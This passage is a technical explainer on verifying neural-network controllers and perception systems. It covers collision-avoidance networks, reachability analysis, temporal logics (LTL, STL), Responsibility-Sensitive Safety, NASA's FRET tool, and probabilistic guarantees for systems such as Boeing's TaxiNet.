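Teuber and colleagues also tested networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. These networks are related to the ACAS Xu networks, which advise turns. There is one network for each previous advisory, and each has 270 ReLU nodes. The envelope came from an earlier proof by Jeannin and co-authors in differential dynamic logic.

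The analysis covered every input with an intruder in level flight, a height difference of up to 8,000 feet and 6 to 40 seconds until a possible collision. It left out the advisory "clear of conflict".

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
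| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

A counterexample here is advice that the envelope forbids. Such advice does not always lead to a collision, but for each of the six unsafe networks the team presents a concrete case in which it does. In one, the network tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then reverses this to a descent at the same rate, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. The envelope's proof shows that better advice would have avoided it.

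The two "safe" results depend on the intruder flying level. When the team let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found near-collisions for those two networks as well. A safety case that cited the proofs would need to state this assumption prominently, since other aircraft climb and descend.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis is the more common way to analyse a network together with its surroundings. The tool starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds. It computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then repeats this for each later step. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered. An advantage of this method is that nobody has to find an invariant or write a proof.

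The computed sets are larger than the true ones, and the excess can accumulate. Suppose the crosswind car's last two positions are known to be within 1 unit of the centre, and a simple tool records only a range for each quantity. In the equation for y₂, the term 2y₁ − y₀ can be as large as 3, the network's output as large as 5 and the wind shift as large as 1. The tool adds these and calculates that the car could be 9 units from the centre. The true limit is 3, because the network's output largely cancels 2y₁ − y₀, but separate ranges do not record that connection. Real tools track many such connections, so their sets grow more slowly.

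According to Daggitt and colleagues, these tools rarely get beyond a few hundred time steps. Teuber and colleagues tried four of them on the cruise-control network, using only 0.009% of the states N³V had covered. Three reached no conclusion. The fourth, NNV, took 711 seconds to prove that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds. N³V took 124 seconds to prove that it was safe for all time. N³V's own developers made the comparison, using tools from a 2022 competition, but the difference is very large.

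Reachability analysis can sometimes give a result that holds for unlimited time, if it shows that no step leads out of a known safe set. Teuber and colleagues tried this with the tool NNV. NNV could not represent the curved edge of the safe set exactly, so they had to leave out the states closest to the edge, which are also the most dangerous. With one choice of settings, this procedure wrongly verified the original network, which was known to cause crashes.

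A time-bounded result may be all that a safety case needs for a task that ends after a few seconds, but for a cruise control it would leave most of the journey uncovered.

### Errors within the bounds and beyond them

The crosswind proof assumes nothing about the pattern of the wind or the sensor errors. It holds even if the sensor always reads 0.25 too high, or if its errors alternate in whatever way is worst for the car. Random testing covers such patterns poorly. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in randomly varying wind, and the network completed a test of 30,000 time steps without a crash. N³V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions become dangerous only after particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produces.

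The proof no longer applies if the wind or the sensor exceeds its bounds. If the wind shifts by 2 in one step, the limit on the next position rises from 3 to 4, so the car may leave the road. Its reading may then exceed 3.25, and ψ doesn't restrict the network's output for such readings, so the network could steer the car further away. But if the gust leaves the car on the road, the guarantee resumes at the next step, because the calculation depends only on the last two readings.

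A monitor in the car could detect some of these violations. Adding the newest sensor error, e₂, to both sides of the equation for y₂ and rearranging gives

s₂ − [N(s₁, s₀) + 2s₁ − s₀] = d₂ − 2e₁ + e₀ + e₂

The car has the value of every term on the left. If the wind and the sensor are within their bounds, the right side has a magnitude of at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2. A larger value means a bound has failed or the model of the car is wrong.

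A smaller value does not rule out a fault. If the sensor freezes at 0, the left side is −N(0, 0), which ψ limits to less than 1.25, so the monitor never raises an alarm, even as the car drifts off the road. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint-Following in Ground Robots* (2019), which applies differential dynamic logic and monitors to a driving robot, acknowledges that faulty sensors and actuators invalidate some of its guarantees. Engineers therefore have to support the bound of 0.25 with evidence about the sensor, such as test results or comparison with an independent sensor.

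## Guarantees about behaviour over time

The crosswind theorem covers every step of a journey of any length. Many other requirements concern order or delay. For example, a lift must stop before its doors open, and a car must brake soon after the car ahead does. Engineers write such requirements in temporal logics, whose formulas are true or false of a whole trace.

### The four operators of linear temporal logic

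Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run as a sequence of separate steps. Computer scientists introduced it to specify programs, and according to Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, roboticists now also use it to specify how a robot should move. It adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- Always, □φ: φ is true now and at every later step. For example, □(doorsOpen ⇒ ¬moving) means that a lift never moves with its doors open.
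- Eventually, ◇φ: φ is true now or at some later step. ◇atGroundFloor means that the lift reaches the ground floor at some point.
- Next, Xφ: φ is true one step from now. □(alarm ⇒ X brakeOn) means that whenever the alarm sounds, the brake is on one step later.
- Until, φ U ψ: ψ becomes true at some step, and φ is true at every step before that. doorsClosed U levelWithFloor means that the doors stay closed until the lift is level with a floor.

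Engineers can nest the operators. For example, □(call ⇒ ◇arrive) means that whenever someone calls the lift, it eventually arrives. Sogokon and colleagues describe this pattern as very common. The same operators can restrict the order in which a language-model agent uses its tools.

### Safety, liveness and runs that end

Once a log shows a lift moving with its doors open, nothing later can undo the violation. Such a log is a "bad prefix", and a property is a safety property if every run that violates it begins with a bad prefix. ◇atGroundFloor (the lift eventually reaches the ground floor) is a liveness property, which means that no finite run can show a violation. If the lift has not reached the ground floor after a week, it could still do so tomorrow.

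Some properties combine safety and liveness. The "until" formula has a safety part (the doors do not open too early) and a liveness part (the lift eventually becomes level with a floor). *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) cites a theorem that every property of runs can be split in this way.

"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in a safety case. Logicians class the requirement that a ventilator eventually restart after a power cut as liveness rather than safety, even though it is vital to the patient. Bensalem and colleagues recommend replacing "eventually" with a deadline. "The system acknowledges every request within 10 milliseconds" is a safety property, and a monitor can report a violation as soon as the 10 milliseconds have passed.

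LTL is also defined over runs that never end, but every log ends, so a monitor needs a way to evaluate formulas on finite traces. The best-known is LTLf, which *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) describes as having exactly the same syntax as LTL. LTLf changes only what formulas mean at the end of the trace. ◇φ requires φ to become true before the trace ends, so ◇delivered is false if a delivery robot finishes its shift with the parcel still on board.

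The end of the trace can also produce odd verdicts. Xφ is true only if there is a next step, so if the lift's alarm sounds in the last record, □(alarm ⇒ X brakeOn) is false, although the brake may have come on a moment later. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) therefore also uses a "weak next", which is true at the last step whatever φ is.

LTLf suits tasks that have finished. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues that monitors should keep the infinite-trace meaning while a system is still running, because its log is only the beginning of a longer run. Such a monitor needs three verdicts: the formula is already certain to be true, already certain to be false, or not settled by the run so far. In the middle of a shift with no delivery yet, the verdict for ◇delivered would be "not settled", whereas LTLf would give "false".

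### Signal temporal logic and its robustness score

LTL has no clock, and its basic statements are simply true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits and real-valued signals such as distance and speed. A parking car might have the specification

◇[0,60] parked ∧ □[0,60] (distance > 0.5)

This means the car is in its space at some point within 60 seconds and stays more than half a metre from every obstacle for the whole 60 seconds.

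An STL formula also has a robustness score, which measures how far the trace is from changing the verdict. For a comparison such as "distance > 5", the score is the distance minus 5. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest.

Suppose a car measures its distance from a cyclist four times, and the specification is that the distance is always more than 5 metres.

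| Measurement | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 12 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Distance minus 5 (m) | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The lowest value is 1, so the score is 1 metre. The claim still holds if every measurement is off by less than 1 metre, even if the errors differ. An error of exactly 1 metre could mean that the third distance was really 5, which is not more than 5. *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* (2017) gives the general rule that if the score is r, every signal that stays within less than |r| of the measured one gets the same verdict. The rule also applies to violations, so if the score is −1, errors below 1 metre cannot account for the violation.

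The score covers only the moments of measurement, so the car may have come closer to the cyclist between the third and fourth measurements without changing the score. If a formula combines a distance with a speed, the score is the lower of a number of metres and a number of metres per second, so engineers have to rescale the quantities before the comparison means much.

Testers use the score to look for failures. A drop from 4 to 1 suggests that the last change made the scenario more dangerous, whereas a simple "pass" gives no hint where to look next. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) uses an optimisation program that keeps changing the scenario to lower the score. A negative score means that the program has found a violation.

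### Margins for learned perception

The margin is especially useful when a neural network estimates the distances from camera images. These estimates are never exact, and a plain verdict is the same for an estimate of 5.1 metres as for one of 12. If a perception contract limits the network's error to 0.8 metres, a score of 1 proves that the true distance was above 5 metres at every measurement. If the limit is 1.5 metres, the true score could be anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5, so the monitor cannot confirm the claim and the car should slow down.

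Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *pacSTL*, compute such intervals automatically. Their method starts from a set of states the system could be in, finds the lowest and highest score for each comparison, and carries both through the operators. They used it to verify a quadrotor's flight and to monitor an encounter between ships. Because the sets are statistical predictions, the interval is correct only with a stated probability.

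In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict the scores directly from images, one for each basic part of a family of formulas. A simple program then takes minimums and maximums of these scores to compute the score of whichever formula the user wants. Neither operation can increase the largest error, so if every predicted score is within 0.3 of the true one, the combined score is too. The developers therefore need to calibrate the monitor only once, and can change the specification without retraining it.

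In tests at a simulated pedestrian crossing, this design gave bounds up to four times tighter over long periods than a simpler monitor that predicts only current values and stores them. The simpler monitor did better over short periods.

Like a perception contract, a margin does not help if the network misses the cyclist completely.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The 5-metre rule is too simple for traffic, where a safe distance depends on speed and brakes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents a fuller definition of acceptable driving, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which was developed at the company Mobileye and interprets the legal duty to take reasonable care. The goal of RSS is a car that never causes a crash. No car can guarantee that it will never be in one, since a car hemmed in on a motorway cannot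 stop other cars from hitting it.

For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the gentlest braking it must then manage, and B is the hardest braking it expects of the front car.

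Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres before it reacts and is then moving at 21 m/s. It needs another 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

A shorter gap is "dangerous" even if neither car is braking, and the rear car must then make a "proper response". It may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² for half a second, and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Induction over these dangerous periods proves that the rear car never hits the front car. Each period begins when the gap is just long enough for the proper response, so it ends without a collision, and the next one begins in the same way.

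The definition does not refer to how the car chooses its actions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, treats it as a control envelope that lets a car at a safe distance accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits. A conventional program can enforce the rule by overriding a neural planner when the gap is too short, so the rule still applies after retraining. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues contrast this with evidence from test drives, which would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

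### RSS as a temporal formula and in a standard

Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos encoded RSS for motorway driving in STL. For the case of one car following another, a simplified version is

□(gapBecomesUnsafe ⇒ (safe R[0,ρ) acceleration ≤ a) ∧ (safe R[ρ,∞) braking ≥ b))

The operator R, "release", means that the condition on its right must hold until the one on its left becomes true. The full formula has separate parts for cars that become too close lengthwise, sideways or both at once, because RSS treats a situation as dangerous only if both distances are too short.

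The team used the formula to sort simulated driving tests in which two other cars manoeuvred at random. The tested car fails the specification "no collisions" even when another car swerves into it. The RSS formula restricts only the tested car, so the tests that violate it are those in which that car responded badly, which are the useful ones for debugging or further training.

RSS was also one of the models that companies contributed to IEEE 2846, according to the working group's slides, *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020). An Intel employee chaired the group at the time, with a vice chair from Waymo. IEEE (2022) published the standard in April 2022 and has since amended it. The standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that any such safety model has to consider, such as how fast a hidden pedestrian might emerge, but it does not prescribe RSS. The working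 group excludes perception errors from the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, covers how to choose values for the assumptions.

### Disputes over the assumed values

The guarantee that RSS proves depends on the numbers in its formula being right. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists many ways they can be wrong. The front car may have better tyres than expected, or hit a fallen boulder and stop almost at once. The rear car's brakes may be hot, wet or worn. Friction can differ even between two tracks in the same snow, so the front car may brake on cleared road while the rear car slides on ice. In the paper's calculations for two cars at 25 m/s, the rear car needs a following distance of about 40 metres with good brakes on a good surface, but can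 need 727 metres if it is on ice and the front car is not.

Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss a collision because it compares only where the cars stop, not their positions along the way. If the rear car in the earlier example brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4, the formula gives a negative number, so the safe distance is zero. Yet the rear car gains 0.75 metres on the front car during its reaction time and another 1.1 metres before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of almost 1.9 metres. The original proof assumed that the rear car has the weaker brakes, and Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover the other case.

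Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated the general objection. If a car assumes that the one ahead might stop instantly, the safe distance in the 20 m/s example rises from 40.4 to 65.4 metres, and traffic no longer flows normally. They want regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ for wet or icy roads. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) adds that under strict worst-case assumptions, every car would have to keep a following distance based on the best brakes on any road, perhaps those of a racing car. This is a reason to use reasonable values, but the guarantee then fails whenever someone brakes unreasonably hard.

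Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded, propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as "flat, dry motorway at 54–56 mph" or "icy hill". Engineers prove RSS for the worst case in each region. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified the region it is in.

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives that task to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Every two seconds the model labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting, and a fixed table converts the labels into values for friction and visibility. In 54 simulated runs in which the car ahead braked hard to a stop, the controller with these adaptive values succeeded every time. The same controller with values fixed for a dry, clear day succeeded in 81.5% of runs overall and in half of those on snow. In most of its failures, the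 car braked and steered harder than the snow allowed and slid out of its lane. It rarely failed to stop in time.

The formal guarantee now depends on a learned model, because the car follows the wrong limits if the model mistakes snow for dry road. The model labelled 98.3% of test images correctly in all four respects, but those images came from the same simulator as its training data.

Sogokon and colleagues report a different criticism, that RSS is designed to avoid blame rather than accidents. RSS does require a car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. But a car can satisfy the following-distance rule and still be in a crash that a more cautious driver would have escaped.

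### First-order past-time logic

RSS describes cars by their positions and speeds. Bensalem and colleagues wanted a language that also covers what a neural network recognises, without referring to the network's internal values. In their logic, each step of a trace contains facts such as "the detector reports a car with probability 0.9". Formulas can include "for every object" and "there exists an object", which makes the logic first-order.

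The temporal operators refer only to the past, so a monitor can evaluate a formula immediately from the log so far. For example, φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") means that ψ was true at some moment and φ has been true ever since. Each complete specification puts "always" in front of such a formula, which requires the formula to be true at every step and makes the specification a safety property.

The first use case is an automated valet parking system. One requirement allows the detector to miss an object in at most one of any X consecutive images. Its formula requires that X − 1 correct images immediately precede every miss. For X = 5, this resembles SMIRK's rule for sequences of five images. It is slightly stricter at the start, because "previous" is false when there is no earlier image, so a single miss in any of the first four images violates it.

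Another requirement shows how easily a formula can drift from the English. In words, a moving car must not have sensed a red light within the last second. The published formula is, with minor changes of notation:

□ ∀t₁: (time(t₁) ∧ ¬stopped) ⇒ ¬∃t₂: (¬stopped S (redLight ∧ time(t₂) ∧ t₁ − t₂ > 1))

This formula forbids the car to keep moving for more than a second after it senses a red light. A car that stops 0.8 seconds after sensing the light satisfies the formula but violates the sentence. The engineers probably wanted the formula, since no car stops instantly.

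The second use case is a pump that infuses an anaesthetic. For each level of sedation, the specification sets a lower and an upper limit on the drug concentration. The pump must inject more when the concentration is below the lower limit, less when it is between the two, and nothing when it is above the upper limit. Another formula gives the rate at which the concentration falls when the pump is off. That formula describes the patient's body, which the pump cannot control, so in a safety case it belongs in the assumption A.

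Bensalem and colleagues accept that a logic this expressive rules out fully automatic verification in general. Engineers can still use the logic for testing and monitoring.

### Logics for video frames

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her and so could not predict her path. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha et al., 2022) uses the case to argue for requirements that span several frames. One requires the system to assign a new object a class within a second and keep that class until the object disappears. In a sequence from KITTI, a public driving dataset, a detector violated this requirement by labelling someone a cyclist in two frames and a pedestrian in the next. A single-frame accuracy score would count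 one error but would not record that the label had changed between frames.

STL cannot express this rule directly because it has no way to refer to "every object in the frame". Timed quality temporal logic can, since its formulas range over objects and their classes. Hekmatnejad and colleagues added spatial relations to create spatio-temporal perception logic. It can require that a car's bounding boxes in neighbouring frames overlap, which rules out sudden jumps in its detected position, or that every three-dimensional box contains at least one laser reading. Checking arbitrary formulas can take impractically long, so their software handles a restricted set. The software checks recordings, while *PerceMon* (2021) describes a monitor that runs during driving and uses a closely related logic.

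Such rules need no human labels, because they compare the detector's output with itself or with another sensor. For the same reason, a detector that calls a pedestrian a cyclist in every frame satisfies the rule about classes. The rules also exposed inconsistent human labels in public datasets.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses formulas that refer to embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network converts an image, instead of named classes. In robot-manipulation tests, the monitor's verdicts closely matched what happened. But the meaning of a formula over embeddings depends on the specific network that produces them, so retraining that network can change what the specification requires.

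### From English to formulas with FRET

Even a short sentence can need a long formula. Sogokon and colleagues cite the rule that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there, which takes many nested "untils" in LTL. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write restricted English instead and generates the formula. Each requirement has up to seven parts: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response. For a robot that helps people dress, one requirement reads:

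```
Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped
```

FRET translates this into LTL. With shorter names, the result is:

□((¬lost ∧ X lost) ⇒ X stopped) ∧ (lost ⇒ stopped)

The first part of the formula covers tracking that fails during the run, and the second covers a run that begins without tracking. "Immediately" means at the same step of the trace, so the formula does not guarantee that a real arm stops instantly. "Upon" refers only to the step at which tracking fails, so a robot that stops for one step and then moves again without tracking satisfies the formula. "Whenever" would require the robot to stay still for as long as tracking is lost.

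*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) formalises 146 requirements from a hazard analysis of a robot. It splits some and merges others that turned out to be equivalent, which leaves 117. An expert supplied numbers for vague wording, based on experience in the laboratory. "In a timely manner" became "within 30 seconds" in one requirement and "within 5 ticks" in another, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. Of the 117 requirements, 82 use "immediately" or "before", and only three use "eventually".

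FRET can also check whether any system could meet all the requirements together. This check found two requirements that conflict when a command is ambiguous and the speech is incomplete. One requires the robot to confirm an ambiguous command immediately, and the other requires it to use a second means of communication before confirming if the speech is incomplete. The check also found that many requirements do not properly define the robot's starting state. It timed out on some groups of requirements, and it ignores probabilities.

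Engineers can pass the formulas on to other tools. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes how to turn them into monitors for robots, and *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) reports on four projects that used them for model checking, theorem proving and monitoring.

None of these tools can detect when a formula leaves out part of the requirement it was translated from. Two of the dressing robot's requirements were that it listens for the user while it is talking, and that it stops talking when the user speaks. Both became the same formula: if the robot detects speech while it is talking, it stops. A robot with its microphone switched off never detects speech, so it satisfies the formula vacuously.

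## Guarantees stated as probabilities

In the dressing robot's requirements, an expert replaced "a high level of accuracy" with a probability of at least 0.9. Engineers can check a number more easily than a phrase, but whether the robot meets this requirement depends on how often each kind of run occurs, so someone has to specify which runs the 0.9 is a share of. These frequencies don't matter for a requirement that must always hold, because it covers every run.

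### Probability over what?

For a learned system, chance can enter in at least four places.

- The system's own random draws: a language model may give an acceptable reply to one fixed prompt in 99 of 100 attempts, which matters for any probabilistic rule about agents.
- The environment: light, wind and other road users differ between runs, even if the network is deterministic.
- The initial conditions: an aircraft that starts in the centre of a taxiway is more likely to stay on it than one that starts near the edge.
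- The choice of test data: a team that had photographed other streets would have measured a different error rate. This changes what the team knows about the system but leaves the system's behaviour as it was.

Two guarantees that state the same probability can therefore protect individuals very differently. Suppose a detector finds 99% of pedestrians on average. It might have a 1% chance of missing each person, or it might always find the same 99 people out of 100 and always miss the other. SMIRK's autoencoder similarly concentrated its errors on one construction worker.

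A probability also needs a unit, such as an image, a step or a whole run. If a system behaves acceptably at each step with probability 0.999, and the steps are independent, the probability that it does so for a run of 1,000 steps is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Nearly two runs in three contain a failure. For 99% of runs to be free of failures, the system can fail at no more than about one step in 100,000.

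If failures are not independent, one can infer very little about whole runs from the failure rate per step. For example, a system with runs of 1,000 steps might fail at one step in 1,000 on average. If one run in 1,000 fails at every step and the others never fail, 99.9% of runs are free of failures, but if every run fails at exactly one step, none are.

### Temporal logic with probabilities

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds a probability operator to temporal operators such as "always" and "eventually". Its formulas describe the states of a Markov chain, a model that gives a fixed probability for each move from one state to the next. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, give this example, with a shortened name:

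P≥0.96 [F detected]

F means "eventually". The formula holds in a state if a run starting there has a probability of at least 0.96 of reaching a state in which the system has detected a violation.

Suppose a monitor has an 80% chance of detecting a violation at each step. It will eventually detect the violation with probability 1, so the formula is true. Engineers usually want a deadline, which PCTL can also express. The formula P≥0.96 [F≤2 detected] requires at least a 96% chance of detection within two steps. The monitor misses the violation twice in a row with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so its chance of detection within two steps is exactly 0.96 and this formula is also true. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm do this calculation for much larger chains.

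It matters where the probability goes in a formula. One requirement in the study comes from an industrial project on automatic taxiing, take-off and landing. Whenever something enters the runway during an automatic take-off, the system must detect it at the next step with probability above 0.99. Here are two ways to write the main part, where G means "always" and X means "next":

- G (incursion ⇒ P>0.99 [X detected])
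- P>0.99 [G (incursion ⇒ X detected)]

If an incursion happens in one take-off out of 200, the lower formula is true even of an aircraft with no detector, because 99.5% of take-offs satisfy it vacuously. The upper formula applies the probability only to take-offs with an incursion, which is what the engineers want. Mavridou and colleagues extended NASA's FRET tool to handle probabilities, and they fixed the position of the phrase "with probability" in FRET's restricted English partly to prevent users from writing the lower formula by mistake.

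### Probabilistic contracts

Contracts can also include probabilities. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) extends the pair (A, G) with a probability distribution over some of the component's inputs. A component satisfies the contract with level β if, with probability at least β over those inputs, its behaviour satisfies (A, G) whatever values the other inputs take. A manufacturer could give a supplier the distribution and ask for a component that satisfies the contract in 90% of runs.

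A probabilistic contract states what its probability is taken over. For example, a contract for a camera system might give a probability distribution for lighting but none for pedestrians' clothing. If the contract requires 90% reliability, the component must work with any clothing in 90% of lighting conditions, and good average performance across outfits is not enough.

Runs in which A is false still count as successes, so a high level is easy to reach if A is rarely true. If two components satisfy their contracts with levels β₁ and β₂, and their random inputs are independent, the combined system satisfies the combined contract with level β₁ × β₂. If the same rain degrades both the cameras and the brakes, their inputs are not independent.

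### TaxiNet: replacing a network with its error rates

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing neural network for steering an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway or runway. A camera on the wing takes a picture, the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing originally required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), which tested the network in a flight simulator.

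Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, asked instead how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway, which means straying more than 8 metres from the centreline, or to turn more than 35 degrees away from it. The team left both the camera and the network out of the model and put measured error rates in their place:

1. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and its heading into left, straight and right.
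2. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it estimated each band and heading for each true one.
3. They combined these rates with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement, which gave a Markov chain.
4. They used PRISM to calculate the probability that the chain ever reaches an error state within a given number of steps.

The measured rates for the heading were:

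| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A reader can work out the first two steps by hand from the published model. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. With the errors in position included, the controller correctly keeps straight with probability 0.61, turns right with probability 0.27 and left with probability 0.12. After a right turn, it turns right again with probability 0.037, which takes the aircraft past 35 degrees. The chance of both right turns is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. The model is coarse, since a single wrong command moves the aircraft into the next 3.2-metre band.

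PRISM analysed 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, and a larger network would not have taken longer, because the chain contains only the error rates. But those rates are estimates, and another tool, used to calculate how far sampling error could affect the result, could not analyse more than four steps in two hours.

The team also tested a run-time check that uses the network's internal signals to reject pictures the network is likely to misread. About 82% of the pictures passed. The network estimated the heading correctly for 76% of those, up from 70% without the check, and the calculated probabilities of error fell. If a picture fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of failures in a row. In the model, each new picture has the same 17.9% chance of failing, so the chance of two failures in a row is about 3%. The real chance could be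 higher, because glare that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next.

### Errors that depend on more than the current state

The same weakness affects the whole chain, which assumes that the network's errors depend only on the aircraft's current position and heading, so that each step brings an independent error. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) showed how much this assumption matters by splitting the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones.

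The analysis uses a separate Markov chain for each kind of light to calculate the probability of an error over two stretches of 20 steps. The table gives the worst-case probability, assuming the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

| Light in the two stretches | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
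| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled images | 30.7% |

The last row comes from a single chain built from all the images, as in the earlier study. In effect, that chain picks the light at random again at every step, so a bright day can turn dark from one step to the next. Its result is about ten times the true figure for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for a dark one.

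The separate chains also give a bound for longer journeys. If the probability of an error in one stretch is at most ε, and each stretch leaves the aircraft in a good enough position to start the next, the probability of an error over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Watson and colleagues proved ε = 0.01 for bright light and a favourable start, which gives a bound of 9.6% for ten stretches. If the light may change in any order between stretches, the smallest ε they report is 0.306, and the bound for ten stretches is 97%, which is almost no guarantee.

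Watson and colleagues advise treating the probabilities with caution because the models are so simplified. Their chains still assume that errors are independent once the light and the state are fixed. A long patch of worn paint could cause the same error at ten steps in a row, which is far more dangerous than ten errors scattered over a journey.

Other researchers have defined the probability over different sources of randomness. *SAVER* (2024) adds random noise to every pixel of TaxiNet's input and simulates 100 metres of taxiing from a start 5 metres off the centreline. It finds that the aircraft does not get within 1 metre of the centreline with at least 90% likelihood. That figure is a probability over pixel noise, so it cannot be compared with a probability over photographs taken in different light. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps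 the network and replaces only the camera, using a learned model to generate images. The proof then depends on how closely those images resemble real ones, which the study measures on held-out images.

### What 3,000 successful runs establish

Engineers can also skip the model and test the whole system. Suppose it completes 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Its true failure rate p need not be zero, but a high rate would make such a result unlikely, since the probability of 3,000 successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

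p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998

If the system's failure rate were above 0.1%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The team can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 99.9%.

This is the simplest case of the Clopper-Pearson bound. If a test of n runs produces k failures, the upper bound on p is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 5%. One failure in the 3,000 runs raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%, and the team would then need about 4,740 runs in total to support 99.9% again. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, chose this method because its bounds are correct at least as often as the stated confidence level. Common approximations do not ensure this.

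The two percentages answer different questions. The 99.9% is about the system, and gives the share of future runs that will succeed. The 95% is about the procedure. If many teams tested many systems in this way, at least 95% of them would obtain a correct bound. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write such a claim as one probability inside another:

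P_data ( P_run (φ) ≥ 1 − β ) ≥ 1 − α

Here φ is the required behaviour. The inner probability is over runs of the system, and the outer one is over the data the team happened to collect. In the example, β is 0.001 and α is 0.05.

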